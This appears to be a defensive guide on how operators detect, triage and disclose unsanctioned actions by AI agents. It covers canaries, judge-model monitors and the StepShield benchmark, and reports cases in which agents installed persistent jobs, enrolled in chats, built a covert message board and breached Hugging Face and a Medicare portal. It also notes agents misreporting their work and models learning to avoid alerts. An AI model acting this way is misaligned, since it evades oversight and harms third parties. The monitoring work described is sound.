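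This method takes little computing, but it also flags changes in legitimate work. If each of the 400 agents does something new once a fortnight, first occurrences alone produce about 29 alerts a day. An update to the model may change all the agents' behaviour at once. The method also misses anything that was already going on when the company recorded the baseline, so an agent that had always been in an unapproved channel would look normal.

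*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes monitors trained only on healthy runs, with the whole process taking under a millisecond per step. One check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46 per cent of the cases in which Dubey injected corrupted content. That check is closer to a fixed rule than to a learned baseline. The study also concerns agents that fail at their work, for example by looping or inventing results. The build-repair agent succeeded at its work, so a monitor for failures might well not have flagged its session.

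### Canaries

A canary is a planted file, credential or address that has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. For example, a company can put a fake password file in a folder that no agent's task should involve and set an alert for any access. A planted credential should not give access to anything of value, in case an agent or an intruder uses it.

CISA issued guidance on such decoys on 16 September, aimed at human intruders who use legitimate credentials and a system's own tools. When an agent exceeds its task, its account and commands look ordinary too. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys*, access to a realistic fake file that legitimate users have no reason to open is a high-confidence signal. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices also suggest using canaries to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended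 bounds.

An opened canary file is a less certain signal with agents than with people. An agent searching a whole shared drive for a build setting may open the planted file, and so may backup software. The company therefore excludes the backup account from alerts and keeps canaries out of places that agents are approved to search.

Canaries take a few hours to set up and produce few alerts, but an agent may never touch one. Suppose the company puts canaries in 20 of 1,000 folders, and an agent opens 30 folders at random outside its task. The chance that it opens at least one with a canary is about 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. The build-repair agent opened no such folder, so the company would have learned nothing about the nightly job. A decoy chat channel that nobody has a reason to join might have caught the agent, but only if the agent had chosen that channel.

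### A second model that reads transcripts

A second model can interpret a task and judge whether an action belongs to it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) used GPT-5-nano as the judge of an agent that had orders to protect a piece of information while working in a team chat with another agent. The judge received the operator's instructions, the task and the agent's history. It had to consider set questions, such as whether the agent had shared the protected value or offered to, and then give a score from 0 (no sign of a broken rule) to 10 (very likely). The prompt included a reminder that harmless actions sometimes look suspicious.

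The invented company builds its questions from the class cards. The question for self-installation is whether the agent created anything that will remain after the task. The judge must give the number of the tool call behind each finding so that a reviewer can look it up. According to Help Net Security, CISA's logging guidance treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. The company treats the judge's findings the same way and confirms an incident only from the logs.

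The judge can miss what a script did, and it can also accept a false account from the agent. In *The Agent Knew*, agents kept misreporting their actions even after the researchers inserted the true activity log into their context. The judge should therefore check each claim against the tool calls and never rely on the final summary.

OpenAI has used a monitor that reads the transcripts of its internal coding agents. Over five months it covered tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from OpenAI's own tests, and none of the real conversations reached the highest severity. That number of alerts would be manageable for most operators. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many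 events both the employees and the monitor missed.

Some violations can't be detected from a single transcript. Suppose an agent has approval to read salaries for payroll work and to answer a recruiter's questions from a list of job grades. If it gives the recruiter a suspiciously precise pay estimate, each call had approval, and the transcript doesn't show whether the estimate depended on the salaries. An operator can check by running the request again without the salary data and comparing the answers. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that a monitor limited to one transcript can't enforce this kind of restriction without false alerts. The operator has to review those alerts, audit samples afterwards or compare runs. The operator could instead prevent the problem by generating each answer only from data approved for that purpose, which takes an extra run. The argument is mainly theoretical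 so far, and nobody has measured how often such violations occur in realistic work with many tools.

### StepShield and early detection

A company that finds the nightly job on the afternoon the agent creates it can delete the job before it runs. If the company takes a week to find it, the agent has already run about seven times without supervision. An ordinary accuracy score counts both detections as successes. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in timing with a set of test cases first published in January.

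The researchers started from documented incidents and, according to a revised text, from events they had seen in companies' own use of agents. In one of these, a coding agent added a persistent scheduled job while configuring a build pipeline, much as the invented build-repair agent did. A language model then wrote each test run step by step. The researchers told it whether the run should be clean or rogue and, if rogue, which violation to include and at which step. The runs are 3 to 20 steps long. Reviewers' agreement on where the violations began had a kappa of 0.82.

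The January collection has 9,213 runs. Half of the 1,278 training runs are rogue, as are 8.1 per cent of the 7,935 test runs. The January version sorts violations into unauthorised file operations, secret exfiltration, resource abuse, instruction violation, test manipulation and deceptive completion (reporting unfinished work as done). The revised text instead uses data exfiltration, privilege escalation, resource hijacking, supply chain attack, destructive action and covert persistence. Covert persistence is close to self-installation, but neither list has a category for self-enrolment.

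The main measure is the early intervention rate, which the January version defines as

early intervention rate = rogue runs flagged at or before the first violating step / all rogue runs

Suppose a detector flags four of ten rogue runs at the violating step and three more at later steps. It has caught seven of the ten, but its early intervention rate is 0.4 because it flagged only four at the violating step. The intervention gap is the average number of steps between the violation and the alert. Tokens saved is the share of the agent's remaining processing that an operator would avoid by stopping the run at the alert.

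| Detector | Method | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap (steps) | Accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | Searches for text patterns | 0.26 | 0.42 | 56% | Under 1 ms |
| ConstraintGuard | Checks explicit limits, such as permitted folders | 0.18 | 0.25 | 50% | About 5 ms |
| LLMJudge | GPT-4.1-mini reads each step | 0.59 | 0.20 | 63% | About 500 ms |
| HybridGuard | Uses the two cheap detectors, then the judge if they are unsure | 0.41 | 0.85 | 66% | About 75 ms |

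The judge's accuracy is only seven percentage points above that of the text patterns, but its early intervention rate is more than twice as high. HybridGuard is the most accurate detector but takes the most steps to raise an alert. All four detectors did worse on subtle violations, where a reviewer has to connect several steps. The judge's rate fell from 0.78 on obvious cases to 0.38 on subtle ones, and StaticGuard's fell from 0.42 to 0.08.

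The revised text gives 0.59 as the detection rate within a window of three steps, counting only rogue runs that the judge catches at some point. With a window of one step, the rate is 0.34. The judge's advantage over text patterns remains at every window that Felicia and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the 0.59 figure.

How soon an alert must arrive depends on the incident class. An alert within a few hours may be enough for a nightly job, but an external write exposes data as soon as the call succeeds, so only a check before the call can prevent the exposure. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor checks actions after they happen, though faster processing could eventually make the check earlier. Sidhu and colleagues write that AI providers often combine real-time filters with slower classifiers that run soon afterwards and periodic reviews of stored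 logs.

An operator could also try to predict a violation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* includes a second prompt for this, which has the judge look for signs such as refusals that become weaker or more conditional. Alerting at that stage leaves more time to intervene, but some of the flagged agents would never have broken the rule.

### What constructed runs can show

Constructed runs are useful because their makers know where each violation starts. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a model to intervene at the right step, points out that existing agent-safety datasets label only the outcome of a whole run. Such a label can't show whether an alert came in time. Constructed runs also let researchers test several detectors on the same cases, including violations that would be dangerous to provoke on a live system.

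False-positive rates measured on test runs do not reliably predict how many false alerts a company will get, because changing the templates behind the runs can reverse which of two detectors has the lower rate. For the revised text, Felicia and colleagues built 216 additional runs from new templates, half of them rogue. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of clean runs that it wrongly flagged, was 36.4 per cent on the older paired runs and 5.6 per cent on the new ones. StaticGuard's rate rose from 18.6 to 77.8 per cent. The researchers explain that the older clean runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made those runs artificially easy for StaticGuard and artificially hard for the judge.

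The invented company's sessions are also longer, averaging 200 calls, ten times the longest run in StepShield. On the paired runs, the judge's early intervention rate fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Violations that a model writes on request may also be more obvious than those an agent drifts into during a real task. The researchers chose the share of rogue runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

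On the 216 new runs, GPT-4.1-mini caught 95 per cent of the rogue runs. o4-mini caught 88 per cent but wrongly flagged only one of the 108 clean runs (0.9 per cent). With so few clean runs, its true false-alert rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. The judges were models from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Why rare events produce so many false alerts

Suppose that 10 of the company's 2,000,000 daily calls are unsanctioned, and that all 10 are installations or enrolments. A general rule that checks every call catches 9 of the 10, a recall of 90 per cent, and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The matching rule, which checks only the 4,000 installation and enrolment events, has the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

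| | General rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Events checked each day | 2,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Unsanctioned events among them | 10 | 10 |
| True alerts | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| False alerts | 0.001 × 1,999,990 ≈ 2,000 | 0.005 × 3,990 ≈ 20 |
| Precision | 9 / 2,009 ≈ 0.45% | 9 / 29 ≈ 31% |

The matching rule has higher precision because 1 in 400 of the events it checks is unsanctioned, compared with 1 in 200,000 for the general rule. To match that precision, the general rule would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of its current rate. Narrowing the set of events a rule checks is usually much easier than improving a detector that much.

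The matching rule's advantage depends on how completely the register records approvals. With the 40 extra false alerts from unrecorded approvals, its precision falls to 9 / 69, or 13 per cent. The rule also covers only installations and enrolments. If only six of the ten unsanctioned calls were of those types, it would catch 5.4 of them on average and none of the other four, so the company would detect 54 per cent of the total. The company also has to test the assumed recall of 90 per cent.

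A judge that reads every session has the same difficulty. Suppose the 10 unsanctioned calls fall in 10 of the company's 10,000 daily sessions, and GPT-4.1-mini performs as it did on StepShield's new runs. It would flag 9 or 10 of those sessions and about 560 clean ones, so its precision would be under 2 per cent. If 8.1 per cent of sessions were rogue, its precision would be about 60 per cent. OpenAI's experience suggests that a well-tuned monitor can produce far fewer alerts, though its recall is unknown.

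A narrow first stage also saves money. At the StepShield price of $0.30 per 1,000 steps, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for all the company's calls would cost $600 a day. Claude Opus 4, at $15 per 1,000, would cost $30,000. If GPT-4.1-mini reads only the 29 sessions behind the matching rule's alerts, at 200 calls each, it costs less than $2 a day. The company uses it to rank these alerts and lets a person dismiss them, because the doubtful cases that reach this stage are probably harder than the average test run.

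### Choosing a method for each class

Matching suits incident classes that leave a lasting item, while a second model suits classes that depend on what a text means. The invented company's choices for its six classes are listed below.

| Class | Main method | Supporting method | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-installation | Register match | Fixed rule for any job that starts an agent | Items on computers whose logs the company doesn't collect |
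| Self-enrolment | Register match | Fixed rule for sign-up pages and confirmation emails | Accounts at outside services |
| Unapproved credential use | Register match on each sign-in | Canary credentials | Keys that belong to other organisations |
| Unapproved external write | Fixed rule that checks destinations before the call | Second model | Writes through a channel meant for reading |
| Unapproved agent channel | Second model, with transcripts from several agents | Deviation, such as many agents visiting one unusual site | Messages that look like ordinary work |
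| Altered instructions | Second model that reads every stored summary | Fixed rule for phrases such as "do not tell the user" | Indirect wording |

For external writes, the fixed rule uses the register as a list of permitted destinations, so it needs the same upkeep as the match. The rule would have been a weak defence in the German wiki case if the company had approved that site for reading, because the agents had found a way to write through their read access. The gateway would need to distinguish reads from writes. The second model might notice the writes if the transcript contained the text of the messages.

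Agent channels are the hardest class to detect. One agent's note in a shared folder may look harmless until a reviewer sees that 30 other agents have read it and changed what they do. The company therefore groups transcripts that involve the same folder or site and has the judge read each group together. This costs more than having it read the transcripts separately, and the company does it once a day.

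A company that can run only one method should probably start with the register match if its main concern is self-installation and self-enrolment. It should also give employees and outsiders an easy way to report odd behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Most of those incidents did not involve agents exceeding their approval, so the share may differ for unapproved actions, but a developer who notices an unfamiliar member in the team chat can catch what all five methods missed.

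## Alerts: severity, routing and response

At the invented company, the rule that matches new installations and registrations against the approval register raises about 29 alerts a day, of which about nine are real. The company takes each alert through six steps:

1. Score the severity. Software proposes a score from the class card and the logs, and a reviewer corrects it.
2. Choose a route: wake somebody, open a ticket, or only log the event.
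3. Stop whatever has to stop, on the authority of somebody the company named in advance.
4. Preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up.
5. Decide whom to notify.
6. Record the outcome and close the incident.

If the reviewer finds a valid approval at any point, the alert was false and the process ends there.

### Scoring severity

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses. They suggest that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They leave the scale itself to future work, so for now each operator has to build its own.

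PointGuard AI (2026), a security vendor, rates the severity of published AI security incidents from 0 to 10. Its weighted factors include criticality, propagation, exploitability, supply chain and business impact. These suit a weakness that an attacker could use against many companies. But exploitability is barely relevant when an agent schedules its own restart, and none of these factors measures whether people can still supervise the agent.

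The company therefore scores five factors of its own. The last two columns contain the scores for the build-repair agent's two actions.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Nightly job | Chat membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The agent's own workspace | Other systems or staff in the company | A third party or the public | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Somebody can undo it in minutes | Undoing it takes hours or outside help | Nobody can fully undo it | 0 | 0 |
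| Persistence | It ended with the task | It remains, but does nothing until somebody uses it | It remains and acts by itself | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on oversight | None | The agent can do work that its owner doesn't see | The agent runs unsupervised, hides an action or weakens a log | 2 | 1 |
| Repetition | Once | Several times by one agent | By several agents, or again after a block | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 3 |

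A total of 0 to 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 5 or more is high. The nightly job is therefore high and the chat membership is medium, the same as their default severities. The company chose the bands to fit defaults it had already agreed on, so the match is not evidence that the scale is right.

Some of these scores depend on timing and content. The job gets 0 for reversibility only because it hasn't run yet. After one unsupervised night, somebody would have to find out what the agent had changed. The chat membership gets 0 because the channel contains routine talk about builds. If the agent had joined a channel about planned layoffs, nobody could undo what it had read. Repetition can also raise a modest event to high severity. If 30 agents joined chat channels in the same week, the total would go from 3 to 5, because the events would probably have a common cause.

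Adding up points can hide one very bad factor. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would get 2 for reach, 2 for reversibility and no other points, making it medium, which is too low for a false report to the police. The company therefore rates any irreversible effect on a third party as high, whatever the total. It scores a near-miss as though the action had succeeded, then lowers the result by one band, so a blocked attempt to create the nightly job would be medium.

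### Meta's Sev 1 incident

A case at Meta shows another gap in the scale. In March, The Guardian (2026) reported that a Meta employee had asked for help with an engineering problem on an internal forum. An AI agent posted a solution, and when the employee carried it out, it exposed a large amount of sensitive user and company data to Meta's engineers for two hours. Meta confirmed the incident, which The Information first reported. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given bad advice.

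Accounts differ on how the agent became involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* describes a post that nobody had approved, while *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes a routine query to the agent. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level according to *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* on the news aggregator Particle.news. The site also relays Meta's statement that the agent took no technical action beyond posting inaccurate guidance. The rating therefore seems to reflect the data exposure, which a person's changes caused, more than the agent's unapproved post.

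On the invented company's scale, the exposure gets 1 for reach because the data stayed among employees, 2 for reversibility because they can't unlearn what they saw, and 1 for persistence because the access stayed open until somebody closed it. The total is 4, or medium, although Meta put the event near the top of its own scale. The company's five factors don't measure how sensitive the data is, so it adds a second exception, under which any exposure of customer data or passwords to people without permission to see them is rated high.

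The agent's post would have scored only 2 before anyone acted on it, so the company has to rescore an incident whenever a new effect appears. The post also wouldn't have fit any of the company's six classes, because it went to the company's own staff. An operator whose agents can post on staff forums should probably define a class for such posts.

### Waking somebody, opening a ticket or logging

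Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes per alert to read the task, look up the register and check the receiving system. The 29 alerts from the matching rule would then take about 6 hours a day, most of one person's working day. The general rule, which checks every call and produces about 2,000 alerts, would take about 400 hours a day, the work of 50 people. If employees left 1 per cent of approvals out of the register, the matching rule would produce 69 alerts a day, which would take nearly 14 hours to review.

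The agents work around the clock, but the reviewers work eight hours a day. If alerts arrive evenly, about 19 of the 29 daily alerts come outside working hours, or roughly 135 a week. If the company allows two wake-ups a week, it can wake somebody for only about one in 70 of these alerts. Severity alone can't select so few, because even if only a quarter of the alerts were high severity, there would be about five a night.

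The company wakes somebody only if the event is high severity, the harm will grow before morning, and a person can do something that the harness can't do alone. A job that will start an agent at 2 a.m. meets the first two conditions, but the harness can disable the job until morning, so nobody needs to be woken. If an agent has put customer records on a public website, however, somebody may have to phone the site's owner immediately.

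| Route | Used for | Time to respond | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the person on call | Events that meet all three conditions | 15 minutes | An agent keeps sending out customer records after a stop command |
| Urgent ticket | Other high-severity events | One working hour | The nightly job |
| Ordinary ticket | Medium-severity events | One working day | The chat membership |
| Log only | Low-severity events | Weekly check of a sample | A chat membership that only lets the agent read |

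Alerts with a common cause can share a ticket. The company groups alerts from the same session, and alerts of the same type that appear on many agents at about the same time. The 400 connections that a harness update created overnight would become one ticket instead of 400 separate alerts that take 80 hours to check. Suppose the 29 alerts on an ordinary day fall into 18 groups, and the first alert in each group takes 12 minutes to check and each extra alert takes two. The work drops to 18 × 12 + 11 × 2 = 238 minutes, or about 4 hours.

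Grouping events can hide a serious one among trivial ones, so the company gives each group the severity of its most severe event. It sends a new alert if the group spreads to another system or reaches a higher severity band, and it never delays the first alert to wait for related events. The build-repair agent's job and chat membership came from one session, so they share an urgent ticket.

### Who may stop an agent

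Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers, in which companies typically took seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Most of these incidents involved people, not agents. If the company received its alert at 15:30 and took eight hours to respond, it would deal with the nightly job at 23:30, perhaps after its first run.

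Surveys suggest that many organisations are slow to contain agents. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32 per cent of organisations could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps. ITPro's *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* reports that 76 per cent of respondents believed they could disable a misbehaving agent in under 15 minutes, though only about a third had a kill switch. Security and software vendors that sell products for this problem commissioned these surveys, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Even so, far more respondents believed they could stop an agent quickly than had a kill switch, which is a good reason to decide in advance who has the authority to stop one.

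The company makes it easier to stop an agent than to restart one. Any employee can stop a task they started. The security team's duty lead can stop any agent, or all 400, without asking anyone. After a high-severity incident, an agent restarts only when the duty lead and the head of the team that runs the agents both agree in writing. This rule prevents someone with a deadline to meet from restarting the agent alone.

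Automatic stopping is faster than any of these people, but it also halts agents that have done nothing wrong. If the harness stopped a session at every alert, the matching rule would interrupt about 20 legitimate sessions a day out of 10,000. The general rule could interrupt 2,000, or one in five. Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

- p, the share of alerts that are real
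- H, the harm avoided by stopping at once instead of waiting for a person
- C, the cost of stopping a legitimate task

Ignoring the cost of a justified stop, the company gains on average if pH > (1 − p)C, or

H / C > (1 − p) / p

The matching rule produces 9 real alerts and 20 false ones, so stopping the agent on an alert is justified only if the harm avoided is more than 20/9, or about 2.2, times the harm done by a wrongful stop. For the general rule, the harm avoided has to be about 220 times as great, and few events would meet that threshold.

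The damage from wrongly stopping an agent depends on what the agent was doing. Halting one that is reading documentation wastes a few minutes, but halting one that is moving customer records between databases might leave some records in both places and others in neither. An agent that stops halfway through a software release can leave the company's servers running different versions. The company's harness therefore lets the current tool call finish before it stops an agent, unless that call is causing the harm. For tasks that change several systems, the team also writes down in advance how to complete or reverse a half-finished job.

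The harness can often stop something smaller than the agent. Disabling the nightly job does almost no harm if the alert is false, and the agent can finish repairing the build. Narrow responses like this suit automation because they lower C.

OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI cautions that a flag doesn't prove the agent acted against its instructions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. It advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

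NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. They also recommend ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. The invented company's policy begins with these responses.

| Event | What the harness does at once | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| An agent creates a job that starts an agent | Disables the job and lets the task continue | Duty lead |
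| An agent writes to an unapproved outside site | Blocks further writes to that site | Duty lead |
| An agent uses a canary credential or interferes with a log | Suspends the session and the agent's account | Duty lead, with the security team |
| Five agents trigger the same high-severity rule within an hour | Suspends those five agents | Duty lead, who considers pausing the rest |

Pre-agreed responses let people weigh the trade-offs before an incident, and they work at night. But somebody has to foresee the scenario, and an attacker who plants text where many agents will read it might provoke a mass suspension. A person can recognise such a trick, or notice that a stop would do more damage than the event. The company therefore automates the narrow responses and leaves the decision to stop all 400 agents to the duty lead. The UK AI Security Institute's staff ended all their runs within an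 hour of the first alert in July, so human decisions can be quick when somebody is watching and has the authority to act.

### Preserving evidence and restarting

Cleaning up can destroy evidence. Deleting the nightly job immediately may erase its definition and creation time, so the company disables the job, copies it, and then deletes it. The company's hold on deleting related transcripts and logs also covers the agent's temporary workspace. The company also saves the approval register as it stood at the time, the chat service's member list, and the versions of the model and harness.

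An organisation that trains models has more to preserve. According to the National Law Review, the October practices include preserving model weights, intermediate checkpoints and rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. Without checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, researchers may be unable to tell when the behaviour began.

The investigation should also cover similar agents, which may have done the same thing or have the same fault in their controls. The invented company searches its other agents' accounts for scheduled jobs created since the last harness update. If it finds any, it scores repetition again.

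Before restarting an agent, the operator should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the actions that led to it. The company replays the build-repair agent's recorded calls on an isolated machine and checks that the harness now disables the job. The operator should also record its decision to restart the agent and the risk it is accepting.

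Restarting needs more care during training. The practices warn against recovery procedures that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor raises an alert, the model might learn to avoid triggering alerts while keeping the behaviour.

### The Medicare case and notifying affected parties

In June, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. Help Net Security reports that, as far as is known, the agent did not reach personal medical information. TechRadar identifies the operator as OpenAI and reports that the company notified Australia 84 days after the breach, which would be in late August or September.

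The 84 days include the time OpenAI took both to discover the breach and to report it, so we can't tell from the figure alone which took longer. Either way, unless its own staff had noticed the access, the Australian agency couldn't close the route the AI agent had used or check whether anyone else had used it during that time. Even a breach that exposes no medical records can reveal a weakness that someone else could exploit.

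Under the October practices, operators should begin the reporting stage by notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. If an agent passes through a supplier's server to reach a customer's database, the operator should notify both the supplier and the customer.

The invented company gives itself one working day to notify the other party after a reviewer confirms that an agent reached an outside system. The first message contains the times, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, what it did there, and a person to call. It separates what the company has confirmed from its logs from what it doesn't know yet. The company sends the message without waiting to find the cause, because the card allows ten working days for that and the other party shouldn't have to wait that long to protect itself.

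Lawyers may object that early facts are often wrong and that a written admission can be used in court. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of litigation. They advise conducting investigations and preparing after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is reasonable for analyzing who was at fault, but a list of times and addresses needs much less legal work, and withholding it could leave the other party exposed.

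Outsiders also need a way to alert the organisation. In about 4 per cent of the organisations in the Cequence Security survey, the first sign of trouble came from a customer or outside partner. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend an inbound channel for such reports. At the invented company, messages to that address open a ticket with the duty lead, because a mailbox might go unread at weekends.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

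Whether to tell the public is a separate decision. OpenAI's framework of 16 September is the most detailed process an AI laboratory has published for making it. Any employee may flag a possible case of misalignment and request disclosure. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether the case affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. They assign each case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

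| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

An incident need not cause harm or form part of a wider pattern for OpenAI to publish a report on it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards* reports that OpenAI also says it will favour transparency when a case's significance is uncertain. These rules address one of OpenAI's stated reasons for not disclosing the German wiki activity, that it did not amount to a security incident. A published report covers what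 happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next, according to ITPro.

The deadlines cover the easier cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone to the third track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too. Publishing the details of such a case would help attackers if the agent broke in through a fault that the other organisation hasn't repaired. For the same reason, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI reports to software suppliers, has no strict publication dates. But this doesn't justify delay in telling the affected organisation privately. A framework could set a short deadline for private notification and leave the publication date open.

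The right to flag a case is useful only if somebody acts on the flag. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took any security concerns seriously. The framework gives such warnings a formal route to the safety teams, but OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

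The US practices are also voluntary, but they cover more recipients. They recommend that operators notify affected parties and make any legally required reports, then share information about incidents and near-misses with the centres at NIST and the NSA that wrote the guidance. Reports to the centres should focus on the unsanctioned actions and why they happened, not only on which system an agent compromised. OpenAI says it is working on proposed mechanisms for reporting to the US government, according to The Indian Express. An operator could take its list of recipients from the US practices and its publication targets from OpenAI.

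### How long disclosure takes

The AI security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October it contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years".

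The median is a useful but rough guide. A security vendor chose the cases and decided where one incident ended and the next began, and another vendor's executive counts more than 80 incidents. The ledger can't include undisclosed incidents, such as an agent's action in September that its operator reveals next March, so the eventual median for this period may well be longer. The 70 days also start with the agent's action, not its discovery. They can't be compared directly with OpenAI's targets, because a publication target can't shorten the time before anyone notices the action.

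Manifold also found that companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 per cent of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12 per cent. Without those details, other operators can't check whether they run the same version. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, could be a useful though imperfect reference point. He also thought companies might often need to contact the software's users before going public.

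### Legal duties and closing the incident

Binding duties to report come from laws and contracts, and most depend on harm, personal data or the type of model:

- Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
- California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
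- The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Other rules on data breaches and cybersecurity may apply, depending on country and industry. For a company that only uses agents, personal data is probably the most common reason these rules apply. If one of the invented company's agents uploaded a spreadsheet of European customers to a public site, the 72-hour reporting period would start when the company learned of it, so its lawyers would need to be told the same day.

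The build-repair agent's two actions trigger none of the three duties above. The job was scheduled on the company's own server, the chat belonged to its own team, and neither action exposed personal data. The company also has no outside party to notify. The duty lead deletes the nightly job that afternoon, before its first run, and removes the agent from the chat the next morning.

The incident record then needs the times of the action, the alert, the response and each removal, the final severity, any notices sent, and the outcome. The outcome can be a confirmed incident, a near-miss, a false alert or "unknown". False alerts stay on record with a reason, so that if twenty come from the same missing register entry, the duty lead can have the register fixed instead of closing them one at a time. The duty lead closes the build-repair incident only after both removals, a search for similar jobs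 on other machines, and the cause-field entry due on 28 October.

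## Why unapproved actions go unnoticed

An organisation can keep detailed logs, receive alerts and still miss an unsanctioned action for weeks. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security firm Embroidery, argues that having a system full of logs isn't the same as having visibility: "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this." He slightly overstates this, because OpenAI's tools raised three alerts about the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The first two came before the attack, but OpenAI's response to them didn't prevent it.

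The published cases point to seven gaps, and nearly all of them played some part in the Hugging Face attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents in these tests had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. They could install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service, and many of them reached it through one shared account.

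OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that an agent in a training run left the first message in Artifactory on 12 May, asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a fault in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time, but the leaders handling the incident response in July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

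On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders linked the scanning to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down, and monitoring raised a second alert. This time responders found an unauthorised account and plugins through which agents could run commands on the service. Under the invented company's rules, the account would count as self-enrolment and the plugins as self-installation. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

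Agents set up a new board the next day. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable.

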